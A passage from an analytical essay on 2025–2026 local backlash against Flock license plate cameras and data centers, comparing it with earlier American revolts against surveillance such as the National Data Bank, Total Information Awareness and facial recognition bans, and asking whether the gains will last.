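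The trackers record places that drop Flock, so these figures leave out councils that quietly renew their contracts. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) compares Dunwoody, Georgia, which kept its cameras, with cities such as Mountain View, California, and Fitchburg, Wisconsin, which voted to end their contracts. In New York, the city of Newburgh canceled its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh still uses Flock. Commissioners in DeKalb County, Georgia, where eight officers allegedly misused the system, voted down an independent board to oversee police surveillance.

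In July, the Los Angeles police department announced that it would not renew its contract with Flock because the contract gave the company ownership of data collected in the city, contrary to Flock's public position. But The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that the two sides were still negotiating in September. The city's police commission now requires public comment and a vote before it approves a new plate reader contract with any company.

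### Why local governments canceled

The Institute for Justice gives a short explanation with nearly every entry. Nine of the 89 recent entries list cost, lost state funding or a state restriction as the reason. An official in Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut." Maries County, Missouri, canceled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. Many of the other entries list residents' objections, privacy, police misuse or uncertainty about who could search the data.

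Police chiefs and sheriffs made some of these decisions themselves. The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system." Police in Crystal, Minnesota, ended their involvement in September after residents raised privacy concerns.

Cancellations can also make further cancellations more likely, even if no one changes their mind about surveillance. A department pays Flock partly for access to other departments' cameras, so the service loses value as neighboring departments leave. Richmond's mayor gave this reason in October, saying the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighboring Henrico County had voted to end its contract early.

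Opposition may also spread by imitation. Twelve of the 89 recent entries are in Wisconsin, which has less than 2 percent of the country's population. The neighboring cities of Neenah and Menasha both defunded their cameras in September. This clustering fits the idea that resigned residents start to object once they see a nearby campaign succeed. But Wisconsin residents also saw the same local news, which could explain the clustering too. *Kenosha police ending Flock contract, moving to Axon* (Polcyn, 2026) reports that a Milwaukee television station had documented 148 cases of alleged misuse nationwide, 11 of them in Wisconsin.

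### Cameras that stay up

After a city votes to cancel its contract, it usually has to wait for Flock to remove the cameras, because the company owns them and supplies them as part of a subscription.

Plymouth, Minnesota, is the best-documented case. The city council voted to stop using Flock on September 22, 2026. The next morning the police suspended every local user's account and notified the company, and they later sent a formal letter. They got no reply apart from some contact with a local representative. After more than a week, the police chief told staff to unplug the cameras to be sure they weren't recording. The cameras were still on their poles a month after the vote. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) describes these events. Feder is the motoring journalist whom police had stopped by mistake that summer, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he quotes the chief at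 length and checked two of the cameras himself.

In Surprise, Arizona, many cameras were still standing more than a month after the city ended its contract and told Flock to remove them (Kristianto, 2026, *Surprise residents question why Flock cameras remain up*). Some cities have covered their cameras with garbage bags while they wait (Hughes, 2026, *Flock Cameras Are Being Covered With Garbage Bags*). By November 3, police departments elsewhere were unplugging or removing cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests (Hughes, 2026, *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*).

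Flock has sometimes installed cameras after a city had decided against them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed 16 cameras in October 2025. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge because nobody had canceled an old work order. The City of Cambridge (2025) called this a "material breach of our trust" and ended the contract. Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city's orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras* describes a similar case, where residents spotted two cameras after their city had canceled.

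The Cambridge case looks like poor record-keeping, and a company that loses 90 customers in a month may not have enough crews to collect its equipment. But residents can't tell from the street whether a camera is off. If seeing the cameras keeps people angry, slow removal could prolong the opposition in places where opponents have already won.

### Another vendor or no plate readers

Some cities replaced Flock with a competitor. Denver's mayor announced in February 2026 that the city would not renew its Flock contract. According to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026), he chose Axon, which already supplied the police department's body cameras, to run the plate readers. The new contract would bar the city from sharing its data with federal authorities. Kenosha, Wisconsin, also switched from Flock to Axon.

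Whether this counts as success depends on why people objected. A ban on federal sharing addresses what worried Denver's council in 2025, but it doesn't help people who object to police recording every passing car.

The ACLU warns that replacing Flock with another company's system won't necessarily solve any of the civil liberties problems. Experts interviewed for *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) said Flock's competitors are no better. Hughes (2026) argues in *Flock Cameras Are Coming Down Around The Country* that a replacement could be even more intrusive.

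Other cities rejected plate-reader technology as well as Flock. On August 26, Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its plate readers. It had planned to hire another vendor but no longer will (Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their Flock contracts that day (Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and voted down a proposal to replace the cameras with Axon's. Albany, California, rejected plate readers from Motorola three days before its Flock contract expired.

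The Institute for Justice leaves out governments that only switched vendors, so its 284 cases are mostly places that stopped running plate readers. This is the best evidence that local officials are rejecting plate readers, not just one unpopular company. But the count doesn't show how common switching is, and a city on the list could still buy from a competitor later. The sheriff in Hamilton County, Ohio, left that possibility open by saying the office would only use tools that give it "full local control over sensitive information." Menasha's police chief also objected to Flock itself, saying its dealings with other cities had reduced his trust in it.

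A driver in one of these places may still pass plate readers every day, because the county, the state, a neighboring town or a homeowners' association can run its own. Some cancellations are also narrow. Milwaukee County's board, for example, voted only to remove Flock cameras from its parks.

A few governments made it harder to bring the cameras back. El Paso, Texas, shut down a 150-camera system and barred city officials from deploying any in the future without council approval. El Lago, a small Texas city, began drafting a ban. Measures like these could outlast the current anger because a future police chief would have to ask for the cameras in public.

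### Flock's concessions

Flock has changed its policies several times under pressure. In August 2025 it paused cooperation with federal law enforcement. It had insisted that it had no federal contracts, then admitted to a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) quotes one of the institute's attorneys saying that the announcement might sound like a major reform but would do very little.

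A year later Flock announced the immigration filter and cut default retention from 30 days to seven. If its customers scan about 20 billion vehicles a month and all keep records for 30 days, the database holds about 20 billion records at any time. If they all keep records for seven days, it holds fewer than 5 billion. With seven-day retention, police could still look up where a car had been in the past week, but not where it had been two weeks earlier.

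The actual reduction is probably much smaller because the new default doesn't bind existing customers. De Dora and Villegas Bravo say police exports effectively nullify the limit anyway.

The concessions didn't stop the cancellations. Flock announced the shorter default retention period in August, the month with the most cancellations on record, and the Institute for Justice's list has at least 89 entries for the following two months. Many of those governments had probably started reconsidering before the announcement. But long data retention isn't among the reasons given for any of the 89 entries. Officials worried more about who could search the records, which a shorter retention period doesn't change.

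### State governments

The largest state actions came from two Republican governors. On August 28, Greg Abbott of Texas blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida's transportation department barred all license plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said that where people drive is "really none of the government's damn business."

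The Texas order applies to only one company and one source of money, so a city can still buy cameras with its own funds. The order still led Hewitt to end its contract after losing state funding, Stephens County to drop its plans to install cameras, and Plano to turn its cameras off. Florida's rule covers every vendor but only certain roads. Panama City and Live Oak canceled because of it, and several sheriffs went further and stopped using Flock everywhere, according to The Record.

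These cancellations are weaker evidence of a change in local opinion, because the decision came from the state. The two governors were presumably responding to voters, but neither measure went through a legislature, and a later governor could easily reverse either one. DeSantis leaves office in January 2027.

### Congress, the president and the courts

Federal law has not changed yet. Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an investigation of Flock on August 26. "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," he wrote in a letter his office published. He asked for documents by September 8, including a list of any known or suspected misuse since 2021 and the names of Flock's investors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that he would need the agreement of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership to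 subpoena the documents.

On September 3, Hawley extended the investigation to three other companies, Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026)). He is treating the problem as one the whole industry shares, which matters for cities that have switched vendors. The subcommittee's September 23 hearing was still about Flock in its title, "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network." A hearing can bring out information and put pressure on a company, but it can't restrict the cameras.

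Representative Burchett's bill to ban federal spending on the cameras would go further. It would have to pass both chambers and then either be signed by President Trump or get enough votes to override his veto. Trump said in September that he supports Flock's cameras, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*. Even if the bill became law, cities could keep paying for the cameras themselves.

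A court ruling could have a broader effect. The Institute for Justice's federal lawsuits against Norfolk and San Jose, both active in late August, challenge the use of plate readers without a warrant. If a higher court required a warrant, the rule would apply to every vendor and to cities where nobody has protested. Lawsuits can also influence officials before a judge rules. Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6 to 1 to end its Flock contract after someone sued over a false arrest connected with the town's cameras.

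### Canceled data centers and moratoriums

The results are hard to compare because opponents of data centers are mostly trying to keep new ones from being built, while a city that cancels Flock gives up cameras its police were already using.

At least 25 data center projects were canceled in 2025, and nearly 100 faced some opposition, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. If all the canceled projects had faced opposition, about a quarter of the contested projects were canceled. That is an impressive rate, though developers also cancel projects because they can't get power or financing.

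These figures predate most of the rise in opposition. By 2026, local groups opposed about 1,500 planned data centers, so even if cancellations had quadrupled to 100, they would be less than 7 percent of the contested projects. The number of projects also doesn't show how large they are. The Stratos Project in Utah would use as much electricity as 30 data centers like the one proposed in Tonawanda, so the decision on it could outweigh a year of smaller victories.

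By early 2026, Heatmap had also recorded more than 60 towns, cities and counties with some form of moratorium or restriction on data centers. Some of these measures block real projects. Aurora, Illinois, paused data center development for 180 days after residents complained about electricity bills and other issues, in a county where data centers with a combined capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts already operate. Other measures are precautions, such as the one-year moratorium that Johnson County, Iowa, adopted although developers had shown almost no interest in building there. The count includes both kinds, so it overstates how much construction the measures have delayed.

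State governments have also started to intervene. In addition to the pauses in New York and Texas, Waldman reports a similar order in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro had earlier welcomed the industry. The order held back permits and tax exemptions, and Shapiro attacked "predatory developers." A single town's moratorium may only send a developer to the next town, just as canceling Flock may only bring in Axon, but avoiding several large states at once is harder.

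These are all pauses. Regulators could use the time to write strict rules, or they could finish their reviews and let most of the projects go ahead.

### The votes of November 3

Voters decided some of these disputes directly in the midterm elections. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

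Ballot results are better evidence than polls in one respect, because voters knew their answer could affect an actual project or rule. But the towns that voted aren't a random sample. A measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized and expect to win, so the results don't imply that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way. The measures also restricted construction in different ways, and some were probably much easier to support than others.

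Opposition to data centers had become useful to candidates before election day. In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Republican called his opponent "data center David," and the Democrat replied that the Republican was the one who loved data centers. Since both candidates treated support for the industry as a liability, politicians of both parties may keep pressing data center companies even if local campaigns weaken.

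### What continues to be built

The industry has made concessions too. In early 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. Later in the year the Senate passed a permitting bill that, according to Heatmap, included a landmark provision to protect other electricity customers. These changes could address the complaint about electricity bills without stopping any data centers from being built.

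Construction continues even where people have opposed it. In Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, one of the state's hottest spots for development according to Heatmap, the developer Vantage and the software company Oracle are building a very large data center, and residents say the work has made their water cloudy. In November 2025, Google announced plans to invest $40 billion in new Texas data centers, nine months before the state paused permits. Opponents would have to stop far more than a few dozen projects a year to reduce the industry's forecast growth much, although they have already made it harder to choose a site.

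## Earlier revolts against surveillance and whether they lasted

Most of the opposition's gains are less than two years old. If people have stopped accepting surveillance, those gains should survive after news coverage fades, and it may take five years or more to find out. Americans have revolted against surveillance several times since the 1960s, and most of those revolts happened long enough ago to check whether their gains lasted.

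### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall. At first experts worry about the problem while most people ignore it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. Next they learn that a solution would cost money or require them to give up benefits. Many become discouraged or bored, a newer issue takes over the news, and the old one gets only occasional bursts of attention.

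Anthony Downs expected public attention to surge and then fade mainly for problems that hurt a minority much more than everyone else, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and don't stay exciting enough to hold an audience. Plate readers fit this description fairly well. They record nearly every driver, but few drivers are stopped at gunpoint as a result, and the police value the system.

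The cycle differs from habituation because people can lose interest in a problem without coming to accept it. Downs observed that the laws and agencies people create during the alarm usually outlive it, so the anger at Flock could fade completely and still leave new laws or agencies in place.

### The National Data Bank

In April 1965 a committee of social scientists recommended that the federal government create a national data center to store government statistics in one place for researchers. Critics called it the National Data Bank. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers had trouble finding out what existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the plan for the government, argued that storing the files together wasn't enough because researchers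 also needed to link records from different files.

The same thing alarmed the public. In July 1966 a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held hearings on the plan, and its supporters couldn't explain how it differed from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Newspapers ran headlines such as "A Giant Peeping Tom." The opposition was as varied as the opposition to Flock. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both objected, the Daughters of the American Revolution passed a resolution, and a nun wrote to her congressman. Dunn told colleagues he didn't have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off," though he later called his scant discussion of privacy "a gigantic oversight."

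Nobody had built the center, so there was no hardware to notice. Kraus points out that the proposals gave few details about what it would contain, and people imagined the rest. Hearings and headlines alone can evidently draw public attention to a harm.

The government had dropped the plan by 1970. Four years later, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which sets rules for how federal agencies collect, use and share personal records. Kraus treats the act as the outcome of the data center debate, while Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) credits Watergate and the exposure of the FBI's covert campaign against political groups. Both probably mattered. The first wave of anger produced few laws. Between 1967 and 1970, for example, members of Congress introduced 114 bills to limit the questions on the census, and none became law. But Senator Sam Ervin, whose subcommittee had taken an early interest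 in the data center, began a four-year study of federal data banks in 1971. He was still working on the issue when Watergate gave Congress a reason to act, and he became the Privacy Act's main sponsor.

The central data center was never built, but Gallagher complained in 1970 that officials had already implemented "slightly less ambitious versions," including an Army data bank on protesters. A planned computer network for federal agencies raised similar fears in 1974, and in 1988 Congress added a note that the law didn't authorize a national data bank. Agencies kept linking records without one. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) argues that the lack of a government system left a gap that others filled. Federal agencies, including the FBI and the IRS, now buy location data from commercial brokers, according to Brookings.

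The idea of a single government database came back in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" and the Washington Post reported plans to build one. Brookings doubts that the Privacy Act could prevent such a database if the government followed the act's procedures, because an agency can allow new kinds of sharing by publishing a notice declaring them a "routine use." Still, the act gave opponents grounds to sue, and by June 2025 they had filed at least 12 lawsuits.

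Courts have since ruled against the administration. WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in June that the administration had unlawfully created a centralized database of private information. In September an appeals court refused to pause a ruling, apparently the same one, against an expanded version of SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a party to the case, says in *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database* that the expanded system violated the Social Security Act. The ruling is therefore not clear evidence that the Privacy Act works, although EPIC has also invoked that act in a lawsuit against a planned master database of citizens.

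The data center fits the beginning of Downs's cycle better than the middle. People quickly became alarmed, but the remedy required few of them to give anything up, because they had never used the center.

### Total Information Awareness

After September 11, 2001, the Defense Department's research agency began a program called Total Information Awareness. Its teams would imagine a terrorist attack, work out which transactions the attackers would have to make, and search databases for that pattern. The records could include travel, medical, housing and veterinary data, some of it from private companies.

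The Total Information Awareness program was easy to dislike. Its name sounded threatening, its logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid gazing at the globe, and John Poindexter, who ran it, was notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The ACLU called the program "the closest thing to a true 'Big Brother' program" that the government had seriously considered. As with the data center, people were reacting to a plan they had read about.

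Congress ended the funding in 2003. According to Brookings, some of the research then moved to another group, which worked with the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That was a separate program, but it shows that similar work continued out of public view after Congress canceled one conspicuous project.

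The Snowden leaks led to a more lasting change. In 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records. In 2019 the NSA shut down the narrower program that had replaced it, and the legal authority for that program lapsed in 2020. Because the 2015 law banned the practice itself, the NSA couldn't comply by moving the work to a different office.

### Google Glass and the glasses that followed

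In 2013 Google began selling Glass, glasses with a small screen and a camera, to early users for $1,500. The device was easy to notice, and people nearby worried that the wearer was filming them. Some bars banned it, and "Glasshole" became a common insult. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. The privacy backlash hurt Glass, but its price and lack of an obvious use probably did too.

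The revolt did not lead to a general ban on camera glasses. In 2021 Meta began selling glasses with cameras in ordinary-looking Ray-Ban frames, and its partner EssilorLuxottica reported in early 2025 that it had sold two million pairs of the second version. The camera is easy to overlook, although a small light comes on during recording. This supports Selinger and Ramjee's view that people tolerate harms they don't notice, and suggests that a company can answer a revolt by making its product less conspicuous.

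Police departments adapt their use of video cameras to public concerns, according to Crawford's *Flock and Urban Surveillance*. When the public is worried about privacy, departments rely more on access to cameras that other people have installed. When the public is worried about crime, they put up their own, with flashing lights and police badges. Both kinds tend to stay up after public concerns change.

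The new glasses may be provoking a revolt of their own. Merchant wrote in August 2026 that Americans seem to "overwhelmingly despise" Meta's latest pair, which many people call "pervert glasses." That could be true even if the glasses sell well, because only the wearers benefit, while the people around them get filmed. Two million pairs would reach fewer than 1 percent of Americans even if all of them had been sold in the United States.

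Glass doesn't fit Downs's cycle, because the public never had to pay for a remedy. A company withdrew a product that hardly anyone owned.

### Bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The harm had become noticeable the year before, when a study found that commercial face analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In an ACLU test that same year, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in mugshots. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Americans learned that Detroit police had arrested an innocent Black man, Robert Williams, after a false match. Boston, Portland and several other cities passed bans around that time.

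New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a steep rise in killings, the council voted to allow it in investigations of violent crimes. Police did not follow even this looser rule. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for about two years.

Virginia's ban was even shorter. A law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically allowed it, which it did a year later. The new law kept some limits, including a ban on tracking an identified person through public places in real time, so Virginians still had more protection than before 2021, when the state had no such rules.

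These two reversals are the closest match to Downs's cycle. People learned of a harm, officials adopted a simple remedy, and then rising violence made the remedy seem to have serious drawbacks. Attention has since faded, as Downs predicted. Crawford says that popular interest in facial recognition has mostly fallen away as journalists and the industry have turned to license plates. The revolt against Flock may be prominent partly because people stopped talking about facial recognition, an older concern.

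Other bans remained in force but were easy to get around. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police departments to run searches for them.

The Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because the system it used to flag suspected shoplifters worked so badly. Crawford still thinks stores and other businesses will inevitably adopt facial recognition widely, though slowly.

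### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego installed cameras on more than 3,000 streetlights in the late 2010s. Officials presented the project as a way to save energy and study traffic. Residents learned in 2019 that the police were using the footage, and in 2020 officers used it to investigate people at the racial justice protests. The mayor ordered the cameras turned off in September 2020.

Opponents then won a more permanent change, a 2022 ordinance that required the council's approval for surveillance technology and regular reports on its use. The city also set up a privacy advisory board. In 2023 the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers from Flock. The board advised against them, but the council approved them.

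The council's unanimous vote in November 2026 to end the Flock contract was the second time in about six years that San Diego had decided to shut off police cameras. The first decision held for about three years, and the advisory board couldn't stop the cameras from coming back. Public attention seems to have faded between the two decisions, but the ordinance from the first round remained and may have helped opponents the second time, because police had to keep explaining the system in public.

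### Plate records in Albuquerque

Albuquerque's 14-day limit on storing plate records is the earliest test of whether a win against plate readers lasts. Protesters won the limit, and the ACLU praised it as one of the best such policies in the nation. By the end of 2025, according to Crawford, the police department kept the records for a full year, twice as long as the period the protesters had opposed.

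Crawford considers this a common pattern. The account comes from one frustrated former member of an oversight commission and leaves out when the period changed and whether anyone objected, but it fits the last stages of Downs's cycle. The oversight commission evidently didn't prevent the change.

Cost probably mattered as well as attention. Albuquerque's early plate readers were expensive Motorola systems, so the police moved them around on trailers. Detectives parked them outside the homes of suspected gang leaders, mainly to intimidate the suspects. As equipment got cheaper, the city could afford to record many more drivers. People had negotiated a storage limit for a few trailers, and it did not last when it later had to cover a much larger network.

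### What made some wins last

The wins differ in how easily someone could undo them.

| What opponents won | What it took to undo or avoid it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Privacy Act | An act of Congress, or a published notice for a new "routine use" | Still law after more than 50 years, with wide exceptions |
| An end to funding for Total Information Awareness | Moving the research elsewhere | Some of the work continued |
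| The end of consumer sales of Google Glass | Another company's decision to sell camera glasses | Camera glasses from Meta six years later |
| Virginia's facial recognition ban | A vote of the legislature | Replaced with looser rules after one year |
| New Orleans's facial recognition ban | A vote of the city council | Loosened after 19 months |
| San Diego's streetlight shutdown | A vote of the city council | New cameras approved after about three years |
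| Albuquerque's 14-day limit | A change of policy | A full year of storage by the end of 2025 |

Limits on surveillance may not last even when they are written into law, as Virginia shows. The Privacy Act may have lasted longer partly because it requires less of the government. It lets agencies publish a notice and continue what they were doing, so they have little reason to campaign for its repeal. Virginia's police, however, had lost a tool they wanted and could point to crimes it might solve.

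The 2015 ban on bulk collection of phone records lasted even though it was strict, but the NSA had come to doubt that the narrower program that replaced bulk collection was worth keeping. The national data center had no users. These cases suggest that opponents do best when they stop a system before anyone depends on it, or when its users don't find it very useful.

If that is right, opponents of data centers have an advantage over opponents of Flock, because nobody depends on a data center that hasn't been built yet. Police who have used plate readers for years will probably ask for them back, and many residents may agree the next time their city has a frightening run of car thefts or killings.

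Dismantling a camera network is also a limited safeguard, because the cameras are fairly cheap to replace. Crawford estimates that a Flock camera typically costs about $4,000, plus $3,000 a year for software, so a city could replace an average network of 24 cameras for about $170,000 in the first year. In Las Vegas and the San Francisco Bay Area, wealthy donors have bought surveillance equipment for the police, which can keep the purchase out of public records.

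An oversight body seems to help if it has real power or stays with an issue for years. Ervin's subcommittee could hold hearings and write laws, and it kept working between the first wave of anger and the second. San Diego's board could only give advice. On this evidence, El Paso's rule that the council must approve new cameras should last longer than a police chief's promise, though a later council could still vote for cameras, as San Diego's council did.

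A handful of well-known cases can't show how often revolts succeed, because protests that won nothing and victories that nobody later challenged would be easy to miss.

### Whether the present anger will pass

Andrew Sharp, a writer connected with the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects the anger at data centers to fade. *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?* (Heer, 2026) quotes his argument that movements driven by social media often lose support as quickly as they gained it. His examples include the campaign to defund the police, the MeToo movement and the flying of Ukrainian flags. His main comparison is with fracking, which people once feared would ruin their water. He says "the work got done in spite of vocal critics," who mostly forgot about it.

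Merchant, writing a day earlier, saw "a genuine, sustained demonstration of rage" at the tech industry. He contrasted it with the milder "techlash" of the first Trump administration, when people were upset about disinformation on Facebook and Congress did little more than scold the companies. As a sign of the anger's strength, he noted that an Ohio grand jury refused to indict a man recorded on camera destroying Flock equipment. A decision by jurors who heard the evidence is more persuasive than cheering by strangers online, but a single grand jury's decision can't show that the anger will last.

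Heer thinks the protests could become quieter without people coming to accept data centers. Companies may build them anyway. He also doubts some of Sharp's examples. Few people still talk about defunding the police, but a Gallup poll he cites found that Americans have less confidence in the police now than in June 2020.

The fracking comparison supports Heer's view of public opinion and Sharp's view of the results. In a Pew survey from spring 2025, 51 percent of Americans opposed more fracking and 45 percent supported it. Support had risen by only 8 points from its low in 2020, so Sharp is wrong to suggest that people stopped minding. But their opposition didn't stop drilling. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* notes that states mostly responded with stricter rules, and sometimes higher taxes, without shutting the industry down. Even when opponents defeated the Keystone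 XL oil pipeline, most fossil fuel development was unaffected.

Data centers may be harder to defend than gas wells were. Fracking's supporters could point to cheap natural gas. Dan Clifton, an asset manager quoted by Heer, admits that data centers create few jobs and suggests that developers talk about property taxes instead. In Downs's terms, the remedy will seem like less of a sacrifice if people can't see what they would lose by it. Millions of people use AI every day, but they are unlikely to connect a slower chatbot with a data center their town rejected.

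The opposition has also grown faster than opposition to the Keystone XL pipeline did. Jane Kleeb, who helped lead the Keystone fight in Nebraska and now opposes data centers, told Axios that "it took us years to build our coalitions." The faster growth could mean that people feel more strongly this time, or only that news travels faster, in which case they could lose interest just as quickly.

The conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation compares the anger at Flock with the reaction to the National Data Bank, but says that this time there was no inciting incident and plate readers seemed to come out of nowhere. The foundation overlooks the immigration and abortion searches of 2025, which alarmed many people who had ignored the cameras until then. It also predicts that a society that trusts neither its government nor its neighbors will eventually demand more surveillance. New Orleans moved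 roughly in that direction within two years. The distrust that makes people hate police cameras may also lead them to buy doorbell cameras.

It is too early to call the opposition to Flock "sustained," as Merchant does. National coverage peaked in the summer of 2026, and cancellations had slowed by October. Opposition to data centers has a somewhat longer record, since it rose in every Heatmap poll from August 2025 to August 2026. Both are recent compared with the revolt against the National Data Bank, which led to the Privacy Act only after eight years and a presidential scandal.

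Opponents of data centers may get a chance at lasting laws sooner than that. Timothy Fox, an energy analyst quoted by Axios, expects data centers to be the most pressing energy issue in state legislatures in 2027, with more states considering whether to set rules on power and water and end tax breaks. Once a legislature repeals a tax break, the industry has to persuade lawmakers to pass it again, even if the public has stopped paying attention.
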